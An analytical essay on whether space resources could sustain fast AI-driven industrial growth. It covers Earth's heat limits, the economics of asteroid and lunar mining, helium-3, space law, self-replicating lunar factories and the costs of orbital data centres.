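Nachtrieb and Smith's 15% growth rate is much harder to defend. It is the rate at which data centres' electricity demand grew over a recent five-year period, but their table applies it to all the world's energy use, including cars, furnaces and heating. Data centres used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 1.6 exajoules. If only data centres' demand grew 15% a year, it would take about 107 years to reach the boiling limit, not 67. Nachtrieb and Smith do separate data centres from other energy use in their computer simulation, where other use grows 2% a year. In that simulation, solar panels cover the planet's land by about 2100 and the deuterium runs out around 2200.

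Growth of 15% for 107 years would multiply data centres' energy use about 9 million times. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow it: more expensive electricity, more efficient chips, a shift from training models to running them, and a lack of new training data. But their simulation keeps the growth rates constant, so none of these can take effect. If the growth rate instead started at 15% and halved every 20 years, data centres' energy use would level off at about 76 times its present amount, a little more than all the electricity the world uses now, and would never come near any limit in the table. It would reach the boiling limit only if the growth rate took more than 70 years to halve.

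Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin. The paper calls collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step" if AI's energy demand keeps growing. The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show that demand is likely to keep growing.

Earth's limits on heat and energy are a useful test of the industrial explosion, because its supporters propose very fast growth. If the world's energy use doubled every year from 633 exajoules, waste heat from fusion or fossil fuels would warm the surface by 10°C in about ten years and bring it to boiling in about 14. Solar power would add much less heat, because Earth absorbs most of that sunlight anyway, but energy use would match all the sunlight reaching the planet in about 13 years. Even with unlimited metal, industry on Earth could double every year for only a little more than a decade unless it produced far more with each unit of energy.

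## Mining asteroids and the Moon for use on Earth

An industry that needs more metal than Earth's mines can supply could look for it in space. In 1962, US Vice President Lyndon B. Johnson predicted that people would one day bring an asteroid containing billions of dollars' worth of metals close to Earth to supply factories (quoted in Russell and Mokal, 2024).

Near-Earth asteroids, whose orbits bring them close to Earth's, are the easiest to reach, but they would add little to Earth's stock of rock. Their combined volume is about 5,000 cubic kilometres, according to *Precious and structural metals on asteroids* (Cannon, Gialich and Acain, 2023). The deepest mine goes down 4 kilometres, according to *The Limits to Growth Are Interplanetary* (Landau-Taylor, 2024), and the rock above that depth under dry land has more than 100,000 times the volume of those asteroids. The main asteroid belt,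 between Mars and Jupiter, holds far more material but is much harder to reach.

Landau-Taylor expects a sufficiently advanced civilisation to expand into space, but he thinks Earth has enough metal for a civilisation much larger than ours. Near-Earth asteroids could therefore relieve a shortage only if they contained something rare in Earth's crust, or if they could replace a supplier who refused to sell.

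### What spacecraft have brought back

The largest asteroid sample ever returned to Earth weighs 121.6 grams, according to NASA. Its OSIRIS-REx spacecraft collected the sample from the asteroid Bennu and delivered it in September 2023, seven years after launch. The Planetary Society's *OSIRIS-REx, NASA's sample return mission to asteroid Bennu* puts the mission's cost at $1.16 billion over 15 years, which works out to about $9.5 million a gram.

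A miner's costs would be very different from those of OSIRIS-REx. The mission would have cost $19 million per gram if it had returned only the 60 grams it needed to meet its scientific goals, because nearly all the money went on things that hardly depend on the size of the sample. ITC.ua's *1.2 billion investment, almost 10 years and 121 g of prey* gives $800 million for the spacecraft, $183.5 million for the launch and $200 million for operations. A miner might not need the maps and measurements of Bennu that the mission also paid for, but would need crushers, a refinery and a large power supply, which OSIRIS-REx did not carry.

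China's Tianwen-2 is also a scientific mission. It touched the small asteroid Kamo'oalewa on 5 December 2026 and collected material with brushes and jets of gas, according to Anews' *China's Tianwen-2 probe collects samples in 1st asteroid sampling operation* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *China gelingt erstmals Probenentnahme von Asteroiden* (2026) reports that more sampling will follow. The probe should leave in April 2027 and deliver its samples by the end of that year.

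The Californian company AstroForge wants to mine asteroids for profit, but its first two missions failed. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that the company could not activate the refining equipment on Brokkr-1, a small satellite it sent into Earth orbit in 2023. In February 2025, AstroForge launched Odin to fly past a near-Earth asteroid, but had trouble communicating with the spacecraft and lost it.

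Nobody has yet refined metal on an asteroid. AstroForge's next mission, DeepSpace-2, aims to rendezvous with one. In September 2026 Wall expected it to launch by the end of the year, while AstroForge gives launch dates of both late 2026 and 2027 on its website. Another spacecraft, Autonomy-1, will orbit Earth in 2027 to test software that runs a mission without commands from the ground.

### Finding an asteroid and getting there

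Asteroid miners usually want the platinum-group metals, which are platinum, ruthenium, rhodium, palladium, osmium and iridium. These metals dissolve readily in molten iron, so most of Earth's supply sank into the core when the planet was young. Some asteroids contain metal from the cores of small bodies that later broke up.

A high concentration of metal does not make an asteroid worth mining. Elvis (2013), in *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?*, counts only those that a company could mine at a profit. In outline, he calculates

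$$N = N_{100}\times P_{\text{metal}}\times P_{\text{rich}}\times P_{\text{reach}}\times P_{\text{eng}}$$

$N_{100}$ is the number of near-Earth asteroids at least 100 metres across, about 20,000. About 4% of them are metallic, and half of those are rich enough to match good mines on Earth. Elvis considers 2.5% of asteroids easy enough to reach. He sets the last factor, the chance that engineers can extract the metal profitably, to 1 because he has no way to estimate it. This gives ten asteroids, and any engineering difficulty would reduce that number.

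The limit on reaching them comes from delta-v, the total change in speed that a spacecraft must make. For a rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed $u$, the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass is

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}=e^{\Delta v/u}$$

Elvis allows a delta-v of 4.5 kilometres per second for the trip out from low Earth orbit. With an exhaust speed of 3.1 kilometres per second, which is typical of the chemical engines on deep-space craft, the rocket must start with 4.3 times its final mass. The median near-Earth asteroid in his data requires 6.65 kilometres per second, which raises the ratio to 8.5. Electric engines have a much faster exhaust, so they need less propellant, but they produce little thrust and use a lot of power.

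Elvis's estimate of ten asteroids may be too high. The 2.5% describes small asteroids, which astronomers mostly find when they pass close to Earth, so the known ones tend to have orbits that are easy to reach. For asteroids over 100 metres, Elvis gives a figure of only 0.1%, which would reduce the estimate to 0.4, so there might be none. But a spacecraft capable of 6.2 kilometres per second could reach 10% of the larger asteroids, which would raise the estimate to about 40.

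A miner would also have trouble telling which asteroids are rich. Cannon and colleagues compiled measurements of iron meteorites, which are fragments of metallic asteroids, and found a median of 41 parts per million of platinum-group metals, compared with 3.9 for deposits on Earth. The richest meteorites contain about 230, less than earlier estimates of 300 to 700. The study lowered these estimates even though AstroForge funded it and employs two of its authors.

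But these grades are for pure metal, and most metallic asteroids are probably mixtures of metal and rock. Even the largest, Psyche, may not be solid metal. A NASA probe should reach it in mid-2029 (Sarfo 2023, *Metals from asteroids*). No telescope can measure an asteroid's platinum content.

*Small Near-Earth Asteroid Surfaces Have Few Precious Metals, Study Finds*, a post by RockDoctor on the technology site Slashdot, describes a survey of 42 asteroids that found no metallic surfaces. This is only weak evidence against Elvis, because if 4% of asteroids are metallic, a random sample of 42 would contain none about 18% of the time.

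An asteroid's size can be uncertain too. International Business Times' *China's Tianwen-2 Probe Reaches Earth's Quasi-Moon Kamo'oalewa* (2026) reported in July that the first close-up images suggested a diameter of about 20 metres, compared with earlier estimates of 40 to 100. Rhein-Zeitung now gives Chinese measurements of 68 by 46 by 39 metres, which make the asteroid's volume about 15 times that of a 20-metre sphere. A company that planned a mine using the July figure would have badly underestimated the amount of material, even with a spacecraft already there.

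### Extracting, refining and returning the metal

Many asteroids are loose piles of rubble with almost no gravity, so a drill that pushes into the surface also pushes its spacecraft away. If the asteroid tumbles, the craft may have to fire its engines continuously until it is anchored.

Weak, porous asteroid rock should be easy to crush, but separating its minerals is harder. Mills on Earth often use water and gravity to separate heavy minerals from light ones. In near-weightlessness, miners would have to use spinning machines or electromagnetic fields instead. The platinum-group metals sit mostly in grains of iron and nickel, so separating those grains first would leave much less material to refine.

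Microbes might also help with mining. On the International Space Station, a bacterium extracted rare earths and vanadium from volcanic rock, and *Microbial biomining from asteroidal material onboard the international space station* describes a later experiment with asteroid material. But *The smallest space miners*, a review of the field, concludes that using microbes to mine asteroids for Earth is not currently viable.

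Elvis estimates that a metallic asteroid 100 metres across weighs about 2.4 million tonnes and contains 24 tonnes of platinum-group metals, assuming a cautious concentration of 10 parts per million. At $50,000 a kilogram, those metals would be worth about $1.2 billion. Bringing the whole asteroid back to Earth would be difficult and dangerous, so miners would have to refine the metals at the asteroid.

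Extracting 20 tonnes a year from solid rock or metal would take about 10 megawatts. Lockheed Martin, which built OSIRIS-REx, says the spacecraft's solar panels produced at most 3 kilowatts. Panels of the same kind would have to cover about 28,000 square metres, roughly the area of four football pitches, to power the refinery.

Landing the metals on Earth may be the easiest step. Cannon and colleagues expect that SpaceX's Starship could bring down about 50 tonnes, so a single landing could deliver all the platinum-group metals from such an asteroid.

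### What a mission could earn

Hein, Matheson and Fries (2018), in *A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining*, worked out how fast a small spacecraft would have to mine to make a profit. In simplified form, the profit from one mission is

$$\Pi = m\,f\,t\,r\,p - C$$

Here $m$ is the mass of the spacecraft, $f$ is how much rock it processes per second for each kilogram of its own mass, $t$ is the mining time, $r$ is the share of platinum in the rock, $p$ is the price of platinum and $C$ is the cost of the mission.

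In the cautious case, a 150-kilogram spacecraft mines platinum for 100 days at a concentration of 10 parts per million, and the platinum sells for $70,000 a kilogram. The spacecraft costs about $166 million to build, fly and operate, and another $818 million to develop. To recover the development cost in five or six years, it has to process its own mass of rock every three seconds ($f$ = 0.35). At that rate it would produce 4.5 tonnes of platinum and a profit of about $150 million. It would also have to carry 30 times its own mass home, which the analysis assumes it does without propellant, using something like a solar sail.

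The results table in Hein and colleagues' paper is inconsistent with this rate. It lists 60,000 tonnes of processed rock, whereas the formula gives about 454,000. If the lower figure were right, the spacecraft would return only 600 kilograms of platinum, worth $42 million, and the mission would lose three quarters of its cost.

Cheaper rockets alone would not solve this. Fleming, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Mining in space could spur sustainable growth*, note that private companies cut launch costs by a factor of 20 in a decade. They ask what would happen if costs kept falling, and argue that moving mines into space could let metal use keep growing with less damage to Earth. But in Hein and colleagues' cautious case, transport in both directions is only 6% of a mission's cost. If factories could mass-produce the spacecraft for $1.5 million each, transport would be nearly 90% of the cost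 and cheaper launches would matter a great deal, but the machine would still process rock no faster.

Fleming and colleagues show how an economy might benefit if space mining became affordable, without predicting that it will. According to Universe Today, they end by asking how governments could reduce the risk for private investors.

### A large delivery lowers its own price

The value of an asteroid is usually its metal content multiplied by today's price. That works for a small delivery, but a large one would push the price down. Hein and colleagues estimate this effect for platinum, starting from yearly supply of about 255 tonnes and an average price of $40,449 a kilogram. In their model each extra kilogram on the market lowers the price by 50 to 60 cents a kilogram. Mines on Earth respond by producing less. If they cut output by $k$ kilograms for each kilogram that arrives from space,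 a delivery of $M$ kilograms sells at

$$p = p_0 - b\,(1-k)\,M$$

where $p_0$ is the original price and $b$ is the 50 to 60 cents. The table uses 50 cents and treats the whole delivery as platinum. The two larger deliveries correspond to asteroids 100 and 160 metres across at 10 parts per million.

| Delivery in one year | Value at the old price | Revenue if mines on Earth cut output by half as much | Revenue if they cut nothing |
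|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 tonnes | $182 million | $177 million | $172 million |
| 24 tonnes | $971 million | $827 million | $683 million |
| 97 tonnes | $3.9 billion | $1.6 billion | Price falls to zero |

The straight-line model is unrealistic for the last entry, because buyers would take the extra platinum long before its price reached zero. Cannon and colleagues expect people to find new uses for platinum-group metals as they become cheaper. A real shipment would also contain a mix of six metals, so the price of platinum would fall less than in the table. But some of the other metals have tiny markets. The world mines only 20 to 30 tonnes of rhodium a year.

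Elvis thinks the first deliveries might not depress prices, since 24 tonnes is only about a tenth of yearly platinum production. But Hein and colleagues estimate that a delivery of that size would lower the price by 15 to 30%. In their model, an asteroid miner makes money only in a narrow range of conditions, mainly when mines on Earth cut production by nearly the amount delivered from space. The model also starts from a price of $40,449, well below the $70,000 in their mission calculation. At the lower price, the cautious mission would earn about $17 million and need nearly 50 trips to repay its development cost.

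The miner could store the metal and sell it over many years, but would have to pay interest on its loans in the meantime. AstroForge advertises margins of about 85% and says one asteroid could supply Earth for 200 years. It might achieve either, but not both if it sold the metal quickly, because the price would fall. Lower prices would help buyers, so a government that wanted cheap platinum might pay for a mission that no investor would.

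### The metals AI needs are not there

Cheap platinum would do little for AI. Hard disks contain small amounts of platinum and ruthenium, and some electronic components contain palladium, but the shortages that threaten chips, data centres or robots do not involve these metals. Hein and colleagues mistakenly describe the platinum-group metals as a subgroup of the rare earths. The two groups are chemically different, and a platinum mine would supply no neodymium for magnets.

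Rare earths are scarcer in asteroids than in ordinary rock on Earth. *Bioleaching as a biotechnological tool for metal recovery*, a review of metal extraction with microbes, gives typical concentrations of 0.5 parts per million of neodymium and 0.26 of dysprosium in asteroids, compared with 27 and 3.8 in Earth's crust. An asteroid of 2.4 million tonnes would contain about 1.4 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium combined, enough for the magnets in perhaps 1,000 to 2,400 humanoid robots.

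The Moon has better deposits. Some of its rocks, known as KREEP after their potassium (K), rare earths (REE) and phosphorus (P), contain roughly 0.1% rare earths, about as much as some of the Chinese clays that supply dysprosium. But unlike those clays, the lunar rock would have to be crushed and treated with strong chemicals brought from Earth, and China would still dominate the refining.

Gallium is among the metals that Cannon and colleagues find scarce in meteorites compared with ores on Earth. A 2.4-million-tonne asteroid with 50 parts per million of gallium, as in bauxite and some iron meteorites, would contain about 120 tonnes, an eighth of what the world uses in a year. That gallium would be worth about $250 million at the 2026 price outside China, or $36 million at the price inside China. Recovery units at a few existing alumina refineries could produce as much every year. Germanium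 concentrations in meteorites come closer to those in ores on Earth, but Cannon and colleagues consider the metal marginal.

The amount of copper needed is enough to rule out bringing it from space. S&P Global expects a shortfall of 10 million tonnes in 2040, and closing it would take 200,000 Starship landings that year, or about one every two and a half minutes. Some asteroids contain iron, nickel and cobalt at higher concentrations than the best ores on Earth, but the world uses so much of these metals that Cannon and colleagues call returning them "a non-starter".

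Asteroid mining would also be slow to relieve a shortage. A mission would take several years even with proven equipment, and the price could collapse before it returned. A shortage caused by an export ban can end as soon as the government suspends the ban, as China did with gallium after less than a year. Better robots would make asteroid mining easier, but the same robots could mine low-grade ores on Earth, where they would have air, water, gravity and access to repairs.

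### Helium-3 from the Moon

Helium-3, a light form of helium, is the other product that would-be space miners often mention. It is rare on Earth, where most of it comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen made for nuclear weapons. The Moon has no atmosphere or strong magnetic field to stop the stream of particles from the Sun, so a little helium-3 has collected in its soil. Helium-3 sells for roughly $20 million a kilogram, several hundred times the price of platinum.

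The American company Interlune agreed in 2025 to supply Bluefors, a Finnish maker of refrigerators for quantum computers, with up to 10,000 litres of helium-3 gas a year from 2028, which weighs about 1.3 kilograms. Lunar soil contains on the order of 10 parts per billion of helium-3, so to supply the full amount Interlune would have to dig up and heat about 130,000 tonnes of soil a year, or 15 tonnes an hour around the clock. A small quarry on Earth handles that much, but nobody has run any kind of mine on the Moon. The gas would bring in about $27 million a year, which is very little compared with the cost of lunar landings.

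Today's AI chips don't need helium-3. It cools some quantum computers to within a fraction of a degree of absolute zero, and physicists use it to detect neutrons. It could also fuel fusion reactors, but it would need much higher temperatures than the fuels most fusion projects plan to use, and no one has built a commercial fusion reactor. Helium-3 would not relieve a shortage of ordinary helium, which chip factories use in amounts millions of times larger.

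### Who may own what a miner digs up

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds all the major space powers. Article II forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or in any other way, but it does not mention extracted material. Some lawyers compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where no country owns the water but a crew owns its catch. Others reply that a miner removes part of the celestial body, and that Article I requires countries to use space for the benefit of all.

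The US Congress adopted the first view in the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015. The act allows American citizens to own, transport and sell the space resources they obtain, subject to the country's international obligations, and disclaims American sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws.

In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring space, and more than 50 countries have now joined. The signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also accept temporary "safety zones" around each other's operations, which critics fear could let the first arrivals control the best sites. China and Russia have not signed and are planning their own lunar research station. China is also interested in lunar resources,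 so it may object less to mining than to the United States writing the rules.

The Moon Agreement, a 1979 treaty, declares the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind" and calls for an international body to manage them. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, China and Russia are not among them.

A working group of the United Nations space committee is drafting principles on space resources, under a mandate that runs until 2027. The committee decides by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia would each have to agree to the principles. Even if adopted, they would not be legally binding.

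Cost is probably a bigger obstacle to space mining than the law for now, although Universe Today argues that property rights in space need clarifying. An American company could already legally sell asteroid metal in the United States, though a country that considered the mining illegal might refuse to import it. Metal mined in space would still be subject to politics, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do there, and a government that licenses a mine can also restrict who buys from it.

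## Industry and data centres in space

Metal from asteroids would cost too much to bring back to Earth, but factories in space could use it and import only what they could not make themselves. Moving industry off Earth would also avoid the planet's limits on energy and heat.

### A lunar factory that copies itself

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents a NASA summer study's design for a lunar factory that could build copies of itself. Rockets would land a 100-tonne "seed", roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried. Over the first year, robots would unpack it into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots would then dig up soil and take it to a chemical plant, which would separate the minerals and extract their elements with acid. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and robots would assemble them. The factory would make 100 tonnes of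 its own components a year, enough for a complete copy.

| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar panels | 22 |
| Robots that pave the site | 12 |
| Making and assembling parts | 0.2–21.6 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Computer, warehouse, vehicles and navigation | 5.2 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The total leaves out three tonnes that the team listed separately for making electronics. Three tonnes would be far too little for modern chips, since one of ASML's EUV lithography machines weighs more than 150 tonnes.

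If each factory builds one copy a year, there are 512 factories after ten working years, with a combined output of about 51,000 tonnes a year. Freitas and Gilbreath also give a faster schedule, in which all existing machines work together on each new factory and every new one joins in immediately. The number of factories then multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of doubling, and exceeds 12,000 after ten years.

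### Why the last few per cent are hard

A factory's closure is the share of its own parts, by mass, that it can make from local materials. Earlier studies estimated closure at 90–96% for space factories that did not copy themselves. Freitas and Gilbreath call the remaining 4–10% "vitamin parts", which are light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

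Closure depends partly on how much soil the factory must process to get enough of each element. For element $n$, the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of product are

$$R_n=\frac{O_n}{E_n I_n}$$

where $O_n$ is the element's share of the product, $I_n$ is its share of the soil and $E_n$ is the fraction that the plant recovers. The plant can extract every element from the same soil, so the largest $R_n$ determines how much it must dig.

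A factory built from only 18 elements could get all of them by processing 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A factory built from the 84 elements American industry used in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms. In both cases, though, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply over 90% of the mass of each kilogram of product. To make 100 tonnes a year, the first factory would have to process half a tonne of soil an hour, and the second 34 tonnes.

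Copper is especially scarce on the Moon. The soil of the dark lunar plains contains about 14 parts per million of copper, so the 6 kilograms in a humanoid robot would require about 450 tonnes of soil. The neodymium and praseodymium in the robot's magnets would require only about 20 tonnes. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil, so a lunar factory would probably use aluminium wiring from the start.

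### Starting with 12 tonnes

A 100-tonne seed is expensive to launch. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose starting with machines that cannot copy themselves and improving them over six generations. The first set would weigh about 7.7 tonnes and include five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth would control remotely.

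The second generation of machines would be worse than the first, weighing 2.5 times as much because only crude alloys would be available to build them. Later generations would make better metals, then plastics, and eventually computer chips. Metzger and colleagues compare this progress to going from the machines of the 1700s to those of the 2000s in a few decades, with engineers on Earth supplying the knowledge.

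In the cheaper version of the plan, rockets land 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years, and the industry grows to 156 tonnes with 60 robots. In the faster version, they land 41 tonnes, and the industry grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. Metzger and colleagues then extrapolate until the industry is a billion times the size of the American economy.

The model's results depend heavily on how fast the printers work. Metzger and colleagues assume that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, while the commercial printers they knew of made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At those speeds, one generation could take ten years to build the next instead of two. They suggest casting many of the parts in moulds, which would be faster. If the machines had solar power for 40% of the time instead of 70%, the final industry would be less than a tenth as large.

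At $10,000 per kilogram, launching enough mass to land 12 tonnes on the Moon costs about $0.5 billion, but this estimate covers only the trip to low Earth orbit. It leaves out the onward flight, the development of the machines and the wages of the people who control the robots. No factory on Earth can yet build a copy of itself without human workers, so developing the machines would probably cost far more than launching them. In a follow-up, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), Metzger expected it to take several decades to establish the industry.

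### Why chips would be the last import

If a factory's closure is $c$, each imported tonne supports

$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

tonnes of factory. That is 25 tonnes at 96% closure and 100 tonnes at 99%. But if the factory keeps doubling, its imports double too. The table starts with a 100-tonne factory that doubles every year.

| Closure | Factory per imported tonne | Imports in year 10 (tonnes) | Imports in year 20 (tonnes) |
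|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 5,120 | 5.2 million |
| 96% | 25 tonnes | 2,048 | 2.1 million |
| 99% | 100 tonnes | 512 | 520,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tonnes | 51 | 52,000 |

Raising closure from 96% to 99% cuts imports to a quarter, which is equivalent to delaying their growth by two years. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one tonne on the Moon requires four tonnes in low Earth orbit. Even if launches cost $200 per kilogram, far below today's price, getting year 20's imports as far as Earth orbit would cost about $1.7 trillion at 96% closure and about $42 billion at 99.9%. A factory of that size could probably afford the lower figure.

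Importing electronics for as long as possible would be sensible, because they are light and the machines that make them are heavy. Each new machine also needs parts that the factory may not be able to make. Freitas and Gilbreath describe closing these gaps one at a time by adding machines, which may create new gaps. A chip factory would create a great many, because it needs ultrapure chemicals, precision optics and lithography machines.

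Metzger and colleagues expect lunar factories to make 90% of their electronics by the third generation, while still importing chips from Earth, and all of their electronics, including chips, by the sixth. They consider making chips on the Moon necessary because after a few decades the chips alone would become too expensive to launch. The first lunar chips would have fewer transistors than those from Earth but could still control motors and furnaces. Making these simpler chips there seems more plausible than making the chips that train AI models, whose production Taiwan dominates even on Earth.

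A lunar industry could therefore make 99.9% of its own mass and still stop growing if nobody sold it chips. Closure by mass doesn't reflect this dependence, just as gallium's low price doesn't reflect its importance. A company with a large lunar factory would depend on TSMC and on any government that could block the sale of chips. It could stockpile chips for its robots, but a stock that would last 20 years at a constant rate of use would last just over four years if use doubled every year.

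### What engineers have made from lunar soil

Engineers have tested producing oxygen more than any other product. Metzger and colleagues describe trials of small oxygen plants on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea in 2008 and 2010. One method passes hot hydrogen over the soil, where it takes oxygen from iron minerals and forms water. Another uses carbon to remove oxygen from much hotter soil. In the 1990s, NASA researchers also extracted oxygen from Apollo samples in the laboratory.

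Blue Origin announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells from simulated lunar soil. This is a bigger step towards a self-copying factory, although the machines that made the cells came from ordinary factories. Nobody has yet produced metal on the Moon, let alone used it to make a working excavator. Real lunar soil is sharp and sticks to surfaces, so a machine that works for a week in Hawaii might not survive years of exposure to that soil in a vacuum.

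### Data centres in orbit

Orbital data centres are a smaller step than a lunar factory, because everything in them would come from Earth. Several companies have begun testing the idea. *TakeMe2Space sets course for orbital data centre, plans six satellites* (Jacob, 2026) reports that the American start-up Starcloud flew the first Nvidia H100 in space in November 2025. Starcloud raised another $250 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $2.3 billion, according to *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (Jewett, 2026).

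Google launched the first satellite of its research programme, Project Suncatcher, on 1 October 2026. The satellite carries four of Google's AI chips and has about one kilowatt of solar power, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them. It eventually wants clusters of 81 satellites flying within a kilometre of a central point, close enough to work as one computer.

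SpaceX's plans are much larger. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) conditionally approved up to one million data-centre satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite company, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed the application, partly because of the risk of collisions. Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026) reports that Nvidia presented the computer for these satellites a week after the approval.

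SpaceX says it will have "supercompute in space" in 2027, according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) reports that the company's licence requires only one working satellite by November 2033, then 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040. SpaceX also needs approval for a final debris plan before it can use orbits above 600 kilometres.

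### Sunlight and heat

A solar panel produces more energy in orbit than on the ground because there is no weather and, in some orbits, almost no night. Google says it can produce up to eight times as much, according to KALW's *Google’s Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026). Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, compared with the 1,000 watts at which manufacturers rate their panels. A panel in almost constant sunlight would therefore produce about eight times as much energy as one on the ground that averages 17% of its rated output, and about five and a half times as much as one in a desert, where the average can reach 25%.

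Solar cells that convert 20 to 30% of the sunlight need about 2,400 to 3,700 square metres per megawatt. The satellite must then get rid of the heat. It has no air or water to carry heat away, so it can only radiate it. A flat radiator of area $A$ that faces space on both sides gives off

$$P = 2\,\varepsilon\,\sigma A\,T^4$$

watts. $T$ is its temperature in kelvin, $\sigma$ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant ($5.67\times10^{-8}$ W/m²K⁴), and the emissivity $\varepsilon$ measures how well its surface radiates. At 300 K (27°C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre gives off about 830 watts, so one megawatt needs about 1,200 square metres. Sunlight and heat from Earth that fall on the radiator increase this area.

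A hotter radiator can be much smaller, because the heat it gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature. At 350 K (77°C), 650 square metres would be enough. Each Starmind satellite will have 110 square metres of two-sided radiators, turned edge-on to the Sun, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) gives a total for the constellation equivalent to 175 kilowatts of computing per satellite. To lose that much heat, the radiators would have to run at about 80°C, and the chips would have to be hotter still. Chips can usually tolerate that, but without much margin.

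Heat therefore makes satellites bigger and heavier but doesn't rule them out. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight with panels that have solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and chips spread out between them. The heat would travel only a few millimetres, and the satellite would not need a separate radiator. But the design requires custom chips, which would have to come from the same factories as all other chips.

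### What launches would have to cost

In October 2025 Elon Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes his calculation that a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of computing. Google, by contrast, thinks orbital computing could become feasible around 2035 if launches cost about $200 per kilogram, compared with $1,500 to $2,900 now.

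The two forecasts can be tested by adding up what an orbital data centre would save. Let $p$ be the launch price per kilogram and $b$ the cost of building the satellite per kilogram, not counting its chips. An orbital data centre breaks even with one on the ground when

$$p+b=\frac{E+G}{\mu}$$

Here, per kilowatt, $E$ is the cost of electricity on the ground over the satellite's life, $G$ is the cost of using a building there for the same time, and $\mu$ is the satellite's mass.

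If the satellite lasts five years and electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, $E$ is about $2,600 per kilowatt. The 230-megawatt training centre described earlier costs $3 billion, apparently without chips, or $13,000 per kilowatt. If the building lasts 20 years, five years of use account for about $3,300 of that. The total saving is therefore about $5,900 per kilowatt.

| Satellite mass per kilowatt | Break-even cost of launch and construction |
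|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk's figure) | $590 per kg |
| 23 kg (4 tonnes for 175 kW) | $260 per kg |
| 50 kg | $120 per kg |

KALW reports that the 4-tonne figure comes from an environmental group that objected to SpaceX's plan. If it is right, Google's figure of $200 per kilogram for launch would leave about $60 per kilogram to build the satellite, which is closer to the price per kilogram of a car than of a spacecraft. Musk's lighter satellite would leave nearly $400 per kilogram. At today's launch prices, none of the three satellites breaks even.

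The result would change if satellites were lighter and lasted longer, or if electricity cost more. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more detailed analysis. It estimates a mass of tens of kilograms per kilowatt and finds that orbit can compete for general computing only if the satellites are light, long-lived and almost always busy, exchange little data with the ground, and are very cheap to build and launch.

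Even a cheap satellite would not make AI much cheaper, because chips account for most of the cost. An H100 has sold for roughly $30,000 and draws 0.7 kilowatts, which works out to about $43,000 per kilowatt. Saving the whole $5,900 would reduce the total cost by only about an eighth. *When to compute in space* (2025) cites a claim that electricity makes up 40% to 60% of a data centre's yearly expenses, but that share would be much smaller if the expenses included buying the chips.

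### Radiation and repair

Fast particles in space can flip bits in memory or permanently damage a chip. Google exposed its chips to a five-year dose of radiation from a proton beam and will next test them in orbit on its satellite. An occasional error may not matter when a model answers questions, but it can spoil a training run that lasts months.

Technicians replace failed chips on the ground, but they are unlikely to visit a million satellites to do so. If 5% of a satellite's chips failed each year, 23% would have failed after five years, and the satellite would deliver about 88% of its planned computing over its life. That would raise the cost of computing by 13%, more than cheap sunlight could save in the example above. Musk counts the absence of maintenance as an advantage, but that holds only if very few chips fail.

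Some work suits orbit already. Satellites that photograph Earth collect far more data than they can send down, so the Indian company TakeMe2Space plans to analyse images on board. It will launch two 100-kilogram satellites in 2028, each with about 1.5 kilowatts of power. This could be a useful business, but it is far too small to affect the growth of AI.

### Which shortages orbit would relieve

The best argument for orbital data centres is that a satellite needs neither a grid connection nor land. It avoids the long wait for power and the local opposition that can block data centres on the ground. It also needs no copper for transmission lines. If AI companies had chips they could not power on Earth, they might pay more to run them in orbit.

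In the much longer run, moving data centres to orbit would also relieve the limit on waste heat, because satellites radiate most of their heat into space. SpaceX called Starmind a "first step" towards a civilisation that uses the Sun's full power in its application, according to FCC (2026). But data centres would have to grow for many decades before their waste heat warmed the Earth enough to be a reason to move them.

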